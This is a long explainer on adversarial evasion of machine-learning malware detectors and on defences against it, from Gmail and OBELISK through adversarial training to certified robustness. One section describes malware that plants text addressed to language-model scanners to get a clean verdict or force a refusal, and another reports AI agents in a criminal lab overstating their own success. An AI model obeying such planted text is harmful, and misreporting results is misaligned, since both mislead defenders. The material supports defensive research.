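Gmail first checks attachments for known malware signatures. Magika then identifies each file's type, which determines which specialised scanner examines it. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for another type of file, Gmail sent it to a scanner not designed to recognise malicious PDFs, so Nasr and colleagues did not have to fool the specialised scanners. Working with Google's staff, they built malware samples that got through the entire pipeline.

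The 90% success rate is for Magika alone, and the evasion of the whole pipeline was a proof of concept. The researchers also assumed that a new malicious file would not match any existing signature. A security product on the recipient's machine might still stop malware that Gmail let through.

Ponte and colleagues ran a broader test on Windows malware using OBELISK, their own version of the three-layer pipeline described earlier. Its first layer contains 236 signatures from public sources and an allowlist of 2,648 Windows system files. The second uses boosted trees with EMBER features, and the third uses Nebula, the transformer that classifies reports of a program's behaviour in an emulator.

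The boosted trees give each program a probability p of being malware. Most versions of OBELISK use a single setting, δ (delta), to set both of this layer's thresholds. They release the program if p ≤ δ, block it if p ≥ 1 − δ, and otherwise leave the decision to Nebula.

The standard version never releases a program based on the trees alone. It sends Nebula every program that the first two layers have neither blocked nor found on the allowlist. The other versions save time by sending Nebula only uncertain cases. Some also save training effort by leaving out examples that an earlier layer can already resolve.

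| Version | Programs that reach Nebula | Training files for the trees | Training reports for Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All that remain after the first two layers | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | Uncertain cases | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | Uncertain cases | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | Uncertain cases | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 |

The team tried 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, with each of OBV1, OBV2 and OBV3. Including the standard version, this made 37 configurations, each set to a false positive rate of about 1%.

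On ordinary samples, saving computation reduced detection very little. With the highest δ, OBV3 detected about 96% of malware. It was also the fastest configuration to train and among the fastest to classify a program. The standard version took at least four seconds per program on average, about ten times as long as most of the others, because nearly every benign program had to run in the emulator. At that speed, checking a million program launches a day would require more than 46 workstations running around the clock, unless the product stored and reused its verdicts.

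### OBELISK under attack

Ponte and colleagues then selected 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven families such as ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a user types. They altered the programs by inserting inactive content from benign software or appending bytes to the file. A search procedure chose additions that lowered the score given by whichever model the attacker had, and the team tested the altered programs on all 37 configurations.

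Each attacker had one of four levels of knowledge. Attackers without access to OBELISK's trees substituted a public model of the same kind, and none of the attackers knew the thresholds in use. The last column gives the approximate share of attacks that the signatures stopped in the standard version.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker tries to evade | Stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
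| No part of OBELISK | Public model | 75% |
| The signatures | Signatures and public model | 25% |
| The trees | OBELISK's trees | 75% |
| The signatures and the trees | Signatures and OBELISK's trees | 25% |

To measure robustness, the team assumed that the attacker could choose the best available alteration for each program, so an attack counted as a success if any alteration got past all the layers. Attacks carried over to the complete system more often when the attacker knew more.

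Signatures, the oldest technology in the system, stopped most of the attacks by uninformed attackers. This is surprising because they correctly classified only about 13% of the ordinary test set, so they caught at most about 28% of its malware. One likely reason is that the alterations themselves triggered signatures. Ponte and colleagues note that some of the content they copied from benign software did so, and the informed attackers avoided such content. The 700 programs also had a different mix of malware families from the full test set, which may explain part of the difference.

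The signatures had an advantage that they would not have against new malware. The malicious test programs dated from April 2022, and the team collected the signatures in April 2025, so analysts had three years to write signatures for those programs. A vendor has many more than 236 signatures, but it may have none that match a new program on the day it appears.

The standard version was the most robust at almost every level of attacker knowledge, and tied with other configurations when the attacker had only the trees. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, and OBV3 was the least robust. So the shortcuts that made OBELISK faster also made it easier to evade, for two reasons.

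A high δ lets an attacker avoid behavioural analysis altogether. Suppose the additions lower a malicious program's probability to 0.03. With δ at 0.037, OBELISK releases the program at once, but with δ at 0.003 it sends the program to Nebula, which may still detect it. The most robust settings of OBV1 and OBV2 were in the middle of the range, at about 0.003 and 0.005. A very low δ also reduces robustness, probably because the trees then block only programs they rate as almost certainly malicious and leave too many decisions to the less accurate Nebula.

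Training on less data also weakened the last layer. In OBV3 with the highest δ, Nebula was trained on only 3,373 reports and stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two layers. The same configuration detected 96% of ordinary malware, so an organisation that compared products only by speed and detection rates on ordinary malware could choose one of the easiest to evade.

Ponte and colleagues recommend the standard version only to organisations that can wait several seconds for each verdict. For organisations without a dominant constraint, they suggest OBV3 with δ at about 0.003. Its detection rate under attack was on average less than 10% below the standard version's.

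Even failed attacks slowed the system. The added content made feature extraction slower, and programs that got past the first two layers had to run in the emulator. The team plans to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload the last layer. In a hospital, such an overload could delay legitimate software even if no malware got through.

These results probably overstate OBELISK's robustness to a determined attacker. None of the attacks targeted Nebula, because Ponte and colleagues knew of no stable public tools for attacking the behavioural layer. Tarallo, for example, depends on a sandbox discontinued in 2021. The attackers also received no feedback from the complete system, because waiting for the emulator after every attempt would have taken too long. But a commercial product may have defences that OBELISK lacks, such as endpoint monitoring and analysts who examine suspicious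 programs.

### What attackers actually do

At a 2022 research seminar, Apruzzese and colleagues heard from industry participants that real attackers guess. Starting from this remark, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

They also examined data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing sites, web pages that imitate genuine ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, experts had to review 9,000 samples that the detector could not classify with confidence. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found decades-old evasion techniques.

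This evidence is weaker than it seems. The 9,000 pages were all near the detector's threshold, so they would not include a page whose attack fully succeeded, because the detector would have confidently labeled it benign. The incident database has a similar gap, because victims cannot report an attack that nobody has noticed. Apruzzese's team answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

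Their argument about cost does not depend on these searches. An attacker normally chooses the cheapest method that works, but researchers rarely measure what a method costs. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human work. Instead, defence papers measured lost performance and attack papers measured the number of queries.

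Counting queries is not enough to judge how practical an attack is, as a 2021 contest shows. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise in the subject. But the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so an attacker short of time might well have preferred the method that used more queries.

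Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers use simple tactics, which is why practitioners have not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to network intrusion detectors, arguing that the most practical attacks make simple changes without any knowledge of the model. However, it cites Apruzzese's team for its claim that gradient attacks are absent in the real world, so it is not independent evidence.

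Nasr's team agrees that such attacks are very rare in practice, but presents Gmail as an exception to the argument about effort. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner normally takes laborious work, while changing a few bytes to fool the file-type model was easier, at least for people who knew how. An attack can also become easy for everyone once an expert has done the difficult part. For example, anyone could have copied the Cylance bypass without calculating a gradient.

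### A criminal testing laboratory

Some criminals test their malware systematically against security products. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a laboratory that the company discovered when an unusual machine, registered under a customer's account, triggered alerts. Its operator was developing malware to evade endpoint products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and kept one test machine without any such product for comparison.

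The operator used several AI agents, programs built on language models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. Some searched published security research for techniques, tested them and reported the results. A human directed and reviewed the work. The laboratory produced nearly 80 software modules to test more than 70 techniques. Sophos linked the activity to ransomware attacks and data theft.

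The agents reported many failures at first, then almost universal success. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support this claim. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, Rafe Pilling of Sophos said that hallucinations, or false statements produced by the language models, had probably contributed to the discrepancy. Sophos has a commercial interest in whether the attacks worked, since its own product was one of the targets, but the agents' unverified reports of their own success are also poor evidence.

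The laboratory is good evidence that criminals work to evade deployed products and can do so by trial and error, but it does not show that they attack sequence classifiers. The techniques included encryption and unusual ways of running code, which can hide malware from many kinds of detector. Sophos does not report that any of them exploited a weakness in a trained model.

Most attackers in Sophos's records used simpler methods. Sophos's *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 38 AI-related cases, nearly all from the 12 months to June 2026. In 30 of them, criminals imitated AI software, often using a fake website to persuade people to install malware. In another case, the attacker broke in through a machine that Sophos's monitoring service did not cover. An attacker doesn't need to know anything about a detector to put malware on a machine it doesn't protect.

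These figures cannot show how common adversarial evasion is, because Sophos selected the cases for their connection with AI and successful evasions would be missing from its records. They do show that attackers have low-effort alternatives, and that a better classifier would not have helped on the unmonitored machine.

### Text planted for language models

Some security teams now ask a large language model what the code in a suspicious file does. Malware authors have responded by planting text in their files that is addressed to the model. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way* reports on an early sample, found by the security company Check Point, that contained instructions to declare the file free of malware. The attempt failed in Check Point's test.

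WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET, describes a later example, a script that a Russia-aligned group used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. One of the script's comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the script, contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. Language models normally refuse such requests, and the attackers apparently hoped that a model scanning the script would stop before it reached the malicious code. The script shows what the attackers were trying to do, but not that the trick worked on any scanner.

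In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examines 84 malware samples that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples contain planted text and belong to four families. Even the best techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of test runs.

However, the text takes almost no effort to add, and it spreads by copying. Fetterman found one comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four authors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced another technique to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. That technique appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by attackers.

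Like the additions in the OBELISK experiments, planted text changes the file without changing what the program does, but it exploits a different weakness. A byte classifier such as MalConv only turns bytes into a score, and nothing in the file can give it a new task. Adding the sentence "this file is harmless" might raise or lower the score because of patterns the network learned in training, but the meaning of the sentence would not matter.

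A language model that checks files for malware also assigns a label to an ordered input, but it receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together and may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. The attacker therefore needs only a sentence that the model might follow, not gradients or training data. Unlike a byte classifier, a language model can also refuse to answer, which leaves the analyst without a verdict.

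The two weaknesses require different defences. Planted text has to be readable to work, so defenders can search for it. Fetterman also recommends building systems to treat any text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) adds that signature rules, measures of randomness and behavioural rules still work on such files, and that the technique is a practical threat only to systems that rely on a language model for the first examination. Bytes chosen to mislead a classifier need not form readable text and may be indistinguishable from the ordinary contents of a benign program.

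### What each premise is worth

Attackers can fool the models in deployed products. Cylance reproduced the attack on its own product, and Google's staff took part in the attack on Gmail. These cases are stronger evidence than any test on a research model, but both companies then changed their models, so the published success rates do not apply to the current versions.

Whether attackers can learn enough about a model to evade it depends mainly on where it runs. If the model is on the endpoint or publicly available, a vendor should assume they can. There is much less evidence that they can if the model runs in the cloud and returns only a verdict. The black-box experiments discussed earlier used research models, whose operators did nothing to limit or delay the attacker's queries.

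Fooling the model defeats the whole product in some designs, but not generally. It depends on whether a single wrong score can release a program or send it to the wrong scanner. A customer cannot learn this from a detection rate on ordinary malware, and would have to ask the vendor or test the complete product under attack.

The weakest premise is that attackers would choose this method. No public case shows criminals using gradients against a malware classifier, and many don't need to evade one. But the Sophos laboratory and the copied comments show that criminals test products and reuse whatever seems to work. If a product has a weakness like Cylance's, attacking the model can be the easiest way to evade detection.

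## Defences tested by attack

BlackBerry repaired CylancePROTECT only after researchers had published an attack on it. Developers can use adversarial training to attack their own model before anyone else does. They search for altered malware that the current model misclassifies, add it to the training data with the correct label, update the model and search again.

### The worst permitted change

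Ordinary training chooses the model's weights θ (theta) to make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each example x with the version of it that the model handles worst:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in P(x) of L(f(x′, θ), y) ].

P(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation. If a malicious file has three permitted versions with losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5, the inner search selects the version with a loss of 2.5, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Another version may then have the highest loss, so the search has to be repeated with the new weights.

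A model trained only on worst cases can lose accuracy on ordinary files. Developers therefore often minimise λ times the worst-case loss plus (1 − λ) times the ordinary loss, with λ commonly set to 0.5.

Training only approximates the formula. The developer can rarely find the true maximum for a deep network, so training uses the worst version that a particular attack finds. The developer must also guess P(x), the changes that future attackers will be able to make.

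### The cost of working programs

The inner search takes a few gradient steps for an image or a power recording. For malware, every candidate should be a program that still runs and does the same harm, and ensuring this requires detailed analysis of its code.

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained MalConv, the byte network described earlier, against three attacks. A replacement attack exchanges instructions for equivalent ones. A displacement attack moves groups of instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. An appending attack adds bytes to the end of the file.

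In earlier work, the replacement attack took 4,424 seconds per file on average. One pass through the training data needed 55,000 batches with four altered files each, which would have taken about 31 years at that rate. Lucas and colleagues limited each attack to ten rounds instead of 200, removed bottlenecks in the code and ran more than 140 attacks in parallel on 13 servers. A pass then took one to ten days.

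The tests used 100 malicious files and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and up to 200 rounds. An attack succeeded if it pushed the file's score below the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the best cases, training against an attack reduced its success rate from 90% to 5% for displacement, from 26% to 6% for replacement and from 84% to 30% for appending.

The model has to train on changes chosen to mislead it, because training on random changes of the same kinds achieved little. Training on random displacement, for example, reduced the displacement attack's success only from 90% to 78%.

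Training on stronger examples sometimes made detection worse. When the training examples had appended content of up to 5% of the file's size, the detection rate on unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%. Training with additions of only 1% avoided this drop and also gave some protection against the larger additions.

### Training on files that cannot run

Attackers need altered malware that still works, but developers may not need working files to train a detector. In 2024, Lucas, Lin and colleagues used this difference to shorten training in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. Their method, GreedyBlock, estimates which blocks of bytes most influence the model's score and overwrites them with bytes that push the score towards the wrong label. The resulting file no longer works as a program, but training on it makes the model rely less on a few influential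 blocks. Training also switches off random parts of the input and of the network's later layers for the same purpose.

The table compares the most robust model from each kind of training. The second column gives the success rate of the most successful of seven attacks: one replacement attack, three sizes of displacement attack and three sizes of appending attack. The detection rate is for unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last column gives the published processor time, converted to days.

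| Trained against | Best attack's success | Detection rate | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 96% | – |
| Replacement | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Displacement | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appending | 80% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three attacks | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock changes | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training a model against a single attack left it vulnerable to others. Training on replacement, for instance, reduced that attack's success to 7%, but the largest appending attack still succeeded 94% of the time. Training on displacement gave some protection against appending, reducing the success of the smallest appending attack from 65% to 36%, perhaps because both attacks insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the model.

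The figure of 17% is probably somewhat optimistic. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 GreedyBlock models with different settings, attacked them all and reported the most robust. They selected and measured that model with the same attacks and the same 100 files, so part of its lead may be luck. The 11 days also exclude the other 374 models and the several months spent attacking them. To shorten such searches, the team developed indicators that are quick to compute, such as how smoothly each byte's influence on the score varies from one byte to the next. The robustness they predicted from these indicators correlated closely with the measured robustness (r ≥ 0.90), so a developer could reserve the slow attacks for the most promising models.

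### Robustness against one kind of attack

A vendor also has to keep retraining a detector as malware changes. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested whether adversarial training works on a detector designed for such updates. The detector, AdvDA, turns a Windows file into an image and classifies it with a convolutional network. Each update minimises

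loss on old files + λ₁ · loss on new files + λ₂ · divergence.

The divergence is large if a second network can use the detector's internal representations to tell old files from new ones. Reducing the divergence makes the detector rely more on patterns that old and new files share, so it needs only a few labelled new files.

The old malware dated from March to May 2024. In each month from July to November, Li and colleagues updated the detector with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on malware from the next. They used two attacks:

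- The pixel attack is the iterative gradient method with a random starting point. It has full knowledge of the detector and may change every pixel by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255.
- MalGuise alters working Windows programs. It adds instructions that have no effect and changes how the program reaches some of its functions. It knows nothing about the detector's internals but receives its score after each attempt. The file may grow by at most 5%.

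The table covers five of the nine models compared. The figures are averages over five months and three false positive rates, from 0.5% to 2%.

| Altered training examples | Pixel attack, 8 steps | MalGuise | Detection of unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Pixels, up to 2 steps | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Pixels, up to 8 steps | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| New malware altered by MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
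| Old and new malware altered by MalGuise | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on one kind of attack helped against that attack but did not reliably protect against the other. The small differences between the pixel-trained models and the original under MalGuise are well within the month-to-month variation. Protection also depended on the size of the change. Against the model trained on changes of up to 2 steps, the matching attack succeeded 3.2% of the time and the attack with 8 steps succeeded 75.9% of the time.

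Li and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness depends on the threat it faces. The two failures differ in practical importance. The pixel attack works only in feature space, so its 100% success rate does not show that anyone could evade the detector with real malware. MalGuise is more realistic because it produces actual programs. A vendor who adopted the standard defence from image research would therefore lose accuracy and use more computing time without becoming safer against MalGuise.

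The model trained on new malware altered by MalGuise was the most useful in this comparison. It detected almost as much unaltered malware as the original model, and each update took 0.76 hours instead of 0.24. Altering the old malware as well increased the time to 18.4 hours and cut the detection rate by more than half.

The attack rates are likely to be low estimates, because Li and colleagues attacked only files that all nine models had detected, the malware that the models recognised most confidently. This left between 54 and 541 files for each combination of month and false positive rate. MalGuise's success rate against the undefended model was only 12.9%, but the attack may be poorly suited to that model, as it evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the image network responds little to small local changes, which gives the search little guidance. An attack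 designed for that network might succeed more often.

### A learned attack as a training partner

Most attacks on malware detectors start from scratch with every program. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a network to evade detection as a general skill. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and uses the rewards to adjust its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

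At each step, the policy either adds a fragment of code from a benign Android app to the malware or submits the result to the detector. It loses one point for each addition and each failed submission, and gains as many points as the maximum number of steps for a successful evasion. Any success therefore gives a positive total, which is higher the fewer steps it takes. The attacker trains the policy on a substitute detector and then uses it against the real target, which returns only a verdict.

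The data were 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. The team tested seven types of detector, including linear models, a random forest and neural networks, with three sets of features and two training periods. Pairing every substitute with every target gave 1,764 combinations. All the detectors used static yes-or-no features, so the results do not transfer directly to sequence classifiers. The team calculated how each code fragment would change these features instead of rebuilding and running every altered app.

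REPLICANT got 78.8% of the malware past the target within 20 submissions, with an average of 7.4 per sample. The strongest competing Android attack, by Pierazzi and colleagues, reached 65.2% with the same code fragments. Choosing fragments and submission times at random reached 59.4%, so the fragments themselves accounted for much of the success. Only 43.3% of the programs that had evaded the substitute also evaded the target when the team submitted them as they were, without letting the policy make further changes after a failed submission.

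For adversarial training, McFadden and colleagues gave REPLICANT full access to the detector. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new policy against the current detector, then retrained the detector on every evasive variant the policy had produced during training. They hardened a second group of detectors against Pierazzi's attack in the same way. The table gives the average success rates of new attacks on both groups.

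| Hardened against | REPLICANT succeeds | Pierazzi's attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi's attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Pierazzi's attack always adds the fragment that looks most effective at each step, so it keeps producing similar examples. A policy that is still learning tries many combinations, so the detector trains on a wider range of changes. This explains why REPLICANT's training, unlike the training in Li's study, protected detectors against an attack they had not been trained on. But both attacks used the same fragments, so they were much more alike than a pixel attack and MalGuise.

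The averages do not show that Pierazzi's attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time against one of the neural networks hardened with REPLICANT. Hardening also lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month after training, from 80.4% to 74.8%.

### Removing disguises from a trace

Sequence squeezing, a defence by Rosenberg and colleagues, is meant to undo an attacker's changes to an execution trace before the detector classifies it. It merges API calls with similar meanings into one representative. The detector then classifies s(x(1)), …, s(x(T)) instead of the original trace x(1), …, x(T), where s(a) is the representative of call a. If two Windows calls for reading a file have the same representative, replacing one with the other changes neither the detector's input nor the malware's score.

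Squeezing gives little protection against dilution, because added calls stay in the trace even if they share a representative. Merging also discards distinctions that might help to identify malware, so a developer has to decide how similar two calls must be to be merged.

Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, designed a defence against additions. It rests on critical behaviour units, which are short sequences of calls that together serve one purpose, such as opening, reading and closing a file. The method has three stages:

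1. From unaltered traces, it selects the sequences that best distinguish malicious from benign software.
2. In a new trace, it looks for these units, allowing other calls in between, and deletes every call that belongs to no complete unit.
3. A transformer classifies what remains, using information about individual calls and about whole units.

To find a unit of n calls in a trace of m calls, the method calculates the longest sequence that both contain in the same order. M(i, j) is its length for the first i calls of the unit and the first j calls of the trace, starting from 0 when either is empty:

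M(i, j) = M(i−1, j−1) + 1 if the two calls match, and otherwise the larger of M(i−1, j) and M(i, j−1).

The trace contains the whole unit if M(n, m) = n. For the unit "open, read, close" and the trace "open, check time, read, check time, close", M(n, m) is 3, so the method keeps the unit and deletes both time checks. An attacker cannot destroy a unit by adding calls, because the original calls stay in the same order.

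Zhan and colleagues tested the method on API calls from Android apps dated 2019. They trained a generator on benign traces from half of the data and inserted its output at random positions in malicious traces from the other half. Raising the insertion rate to 40% reduced the F1 score of an LSTM detector from 98.7% to 75.3%. The method's score fell by only 6% in the worst case. The score for ordinary adversarial training fell by 11.4%, although its training examples came from the same generator as the attack.

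Much of the benefit seems to come from deleting calls. Other detectors also became more robust when given the filtered traces, and removing the unit information from the new classifier lowered its F1 score by only 0.8% at the highest insertion rate.

Zhan and colleagues altered recorded traces, not apps, and their insertions came from a generator that had no information about the selected units. An attacker who knows that some of these units are typical of benign software could add complete benign units, which the filter would keep. If the detector divides a trace into windows of fixed length, additions could also push the calls of a harmful unit into different windows. The results are evidence that the defence works against careless additions, but testing it fully would require additions chosen to pass the filter.

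### Watching for a series of queries

A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier submissions instead of changing how the model classifies one program. An attacker searching for an evasive version often submits many variants of the same program, so a simple defence could store a short numerical description of each submission and raise an alarm when more than, say, five recent descriptions are very similar to the latest.

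A low alarm threshold would also flag software companies that submit series of similar files, for example when they scan each day's version of a program before release. Raising the threshold gives attackers more attempts. Attackers can also spread their submissions over several accounts or weeks. If they run the detector on their own machine and it doesn't report to the vendor, the vendor has no record of their queries.

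McFadden and colleagues mention one published stateful defence, MalProtect, but none of the seven detectors they attacked kept a record of past submissions. Their results show that such a defence may have little to record. When the substitute and target had the same design, features and training period, REPLICANT needed an average of 3.6 submissions per program. Programs prepared on a substitute had a 43.3% success rate without any feedback from the target, and a single submission gives a stateful defence no series to analyse. A stateful defence can make searching harder, but it has to be combined with a model that resists prepared attacks.

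### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may not stop attacks designed to defeat it. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester therefore uses knowledge of how the defence works to design the attack. At a minimum, the tester searches for new programs that evade the defended model instead of reusing programs that evaded the undefended one. The tester should also identify what the defence relies on, such as a filter or a record of queries, and attack that.

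Giving the attacker full access to the model is not enough to test a defence adequately, as a random forest in the REPLICANT experiments shows. After 15 rounds of hardening against Pierazzi's attack, new attempts with the same method succeeded only 7.8% of the time. A developer who stopped there could have reported that the detector withstood more than 92% of white-box attacks. But a newly trained REPLICANT policy, with the same access and code fragments and only a better search method, evaded the same detector 77.4% of the time.

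The min-max formula explains this result. If an attack finds a version of a file with a high loss, the true maximum is at least that high, but if the attack finds nothing, the maximum remains unknown. Every measured success rate is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve with the same permitted changes, apart from chance variation in the sample of files.

The changes used in training also limit how well hardening works. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available code fragments. Against these same detectors, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same half, and 91.3% when it could use all the fragments. An attacker can get more fragments by collecting more benign apps, so the developer has to keep extending the training set as well.

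McFadden and colleagues found that monthly retraining on ordinary new apps restored much of a hardened detector's accuracy but let white-box attacks succeed 19.4% of the time. Adding new evasive examples to the monthly retraining reduced this to 0.6%, with similar accuracy. However, the attack policies were trained at the start and never updated. Against hardened detectors without monthly retraining, such old policies succeeded only 0.1% of the time, whereas newly trained ones reached 9.9% in the earlier test. The two tests covered different periods, but the gap suggests that the 0.6% figure mainly measures protection against outdated attacks.

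If a detector passes a demanding adaptive test, a customer can reasonably expect the same kind of attack, with the same resources, to usually fail on similar malware. The number of test files limits even this conclusion. If an attack fails on all 100 files in a fair sample, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate about one in 20 such samples would contain no successes.

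## Defences with mathematical guarantees

When an attack on a detector fails, a better attack might still succeed. A robustness certificate rules this out for a particular input: it is a proof that the detector's decision cannot change under any alteration within a stated limit. If f is the detector, x the input and N(x) the set of all versions of x within the limit, the certificate guarantees that

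f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

The proof also covers attacks not yet invented, even by attackers who know everything about the detector. But it does not guarantee that the decision is right. If a detector mistakes malware for a benign program, a certificate only means that small changes will not correct the mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that a detector both classifies correctly and certifies up to a given limit.

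### Counting edits

For power readings, N(x) can be the set of all series within a small numerical distance of x. This definition does not suit bytes and API calls, because they are symbols. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) also point out in *RS-Del* that a norm can only compare sequences of the same length.

A norm exaggerates small shifts in call traces, as it does in power recordings. Suppose a trace is "open, read, encrypt, write, close", and the attacker adds a time check at the beginning. Every original call moves one place, so every entry differs when the two traces are compared position by position.

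Edit distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of single-element deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The altered trace has an edit distance of 1 from the original, however long the trace is. Appending bytes and relocating instructions are also combinations of these operations. Huang and colleagues consider edit distance a reasonable measure of effort for attacks that make many small changes, because it grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

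An edit-distance limit also admits many files that no longer run. This does not weaken the certificate, because a detector that withstands every allowed edit also withstands the few that leave a working program. A limit of 128 edits to a byte sequence allows more than 10³⁰⁸ versions, which is too many to check one by one.

### Votes on shortened copies

RS-Del obtains a certificate by classifying random copies of a file, a technique called randomised smoothing. It works with any classifier that can label incomplete files:

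1. Delete each byte of the file with probability p, independently of the others. With p = 0.995, a file of one million bytes shrinks to about 5,000 bytes, which stay in their original order.
2. Label the shortened copy with an ordinary classifier that has been trained on such copies.
3. Do this for 1,000 copies and choose the label with the most votes.
4. Classify another 4,000 copies and use the result to calculate a cautious estimate of μ (mu), the share of votes that the label would get over all possible copies.
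5. Calculate how many edits the label is certain to survive. If μ is too low for a reliable decision, abstain.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker substitutes r bytes. Each of them disappears from a random copy with probability p, so all r disappear with probability p^r. A copy without any of the substituted bytes could just as well have come from the original file, so the attacker has no influence on its vote. At worst, the attacker changes every vote for malware among the other copies, which make up a share of 1 − p^r. The new vote share μ′ is therefore at least

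μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − p^r).

Let the deletion probability be 0.995, the vote share for malware 0.99 and the threshold 0.5. After r edits, the file keeps its label as long as 0.99 − 1 + 0.995^r ≥ 0.5, which means 0.995^r must be at least 0.51. For 134 edits, 0.995^r is 0.5109 and the guaranteed vote share is 0.5009. For 135 edits, the guaranteed share is 0.4983, just below the threshold. The certified radius, the largest number of edits the certificate covers, is therefore 134.

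The theorem in the paper gives the same result. For a threshold ν (nu), the certified radius is

r* = log(1 + ν − μ) / log p, rounded down.

Here log 0.51 / log 0.995 is 134.3. The theorem covers any mixture of the three operations, although RS-Del only deletes bytes. Its deletions can remove inserted bytes from a copy just as they can remove substituted ones. If the attacker can only insert bytes, the vote share is at least p^r · μ, which raises the radius in the example to 136. Limiting the attacker to additions, as most malware research does, therefore barely changes this certificate.

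RS-Del calculates the radius exactly, but from an estimate of μ. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues allowed a 5% chance that this estimate would be too high, so an RS-Del certificate is a proof with a small, known probability of failure.

### What deletion costs

Huang and colleagues used MalConv as the classifier and tested RS-Del on two collections of Windows files. Sleipnir2 has about 70,000 files from public sources, and VTFeed has about 278,000 files that people submitted to VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020.

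| Collection | Deletion probability | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

With a deletion probability of 99.5%, the detector's certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, meaning that it classified 91% of the test files correctly and no change of up to 128 bytes could alter those decisions.

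The accuracy figures understate how much smoothing reduces malware detection. The test sets were balanced and every detector had a false positive rate of 0.5%, so nearly all the additional errors were missed malware. On Sleipnir2, the share of malware missed rose from about 1.7% without smoothing to about 7% at 99.5% deletion. On VTFeed, where accuracy was 86.9%, the detector missed about a quarter of the malware.

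Surprisingly, a classifier can work with only 0.5% of a file's bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals survive deletion, such as the file's size or how often each byte value occurs. The byte after a surviving one has only a 0.5% chance of surviving too, so the copies contain almost no complete instructions or words. If the classifier is still accurate, it probably relies very little on the order of neighbouring bytes, which MalConv was designed to detect.

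A variant of RS-Del deletes whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, which leaves the remaining instructions intact. At a 99.5% deletion rate, its accuracy was 96.8%, almost the same as that of the byte-level version. The median certified radius was 137 for both versions, but each edit in the variant can replace an entire instruction, so its certificate covers somewhat larger changes.

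Lowering the threshold can also increase the radius for malware. With a threshold of 5% instead of 50%, the detector would label a file malicious even if only one copy in 20 received that label. A unanimous vote would then certify 597 edits for a malicious file, but only ten for a benign one. This trade-off makes sense if attackers only want to disguise malware. By adjusting the thresholds, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy.

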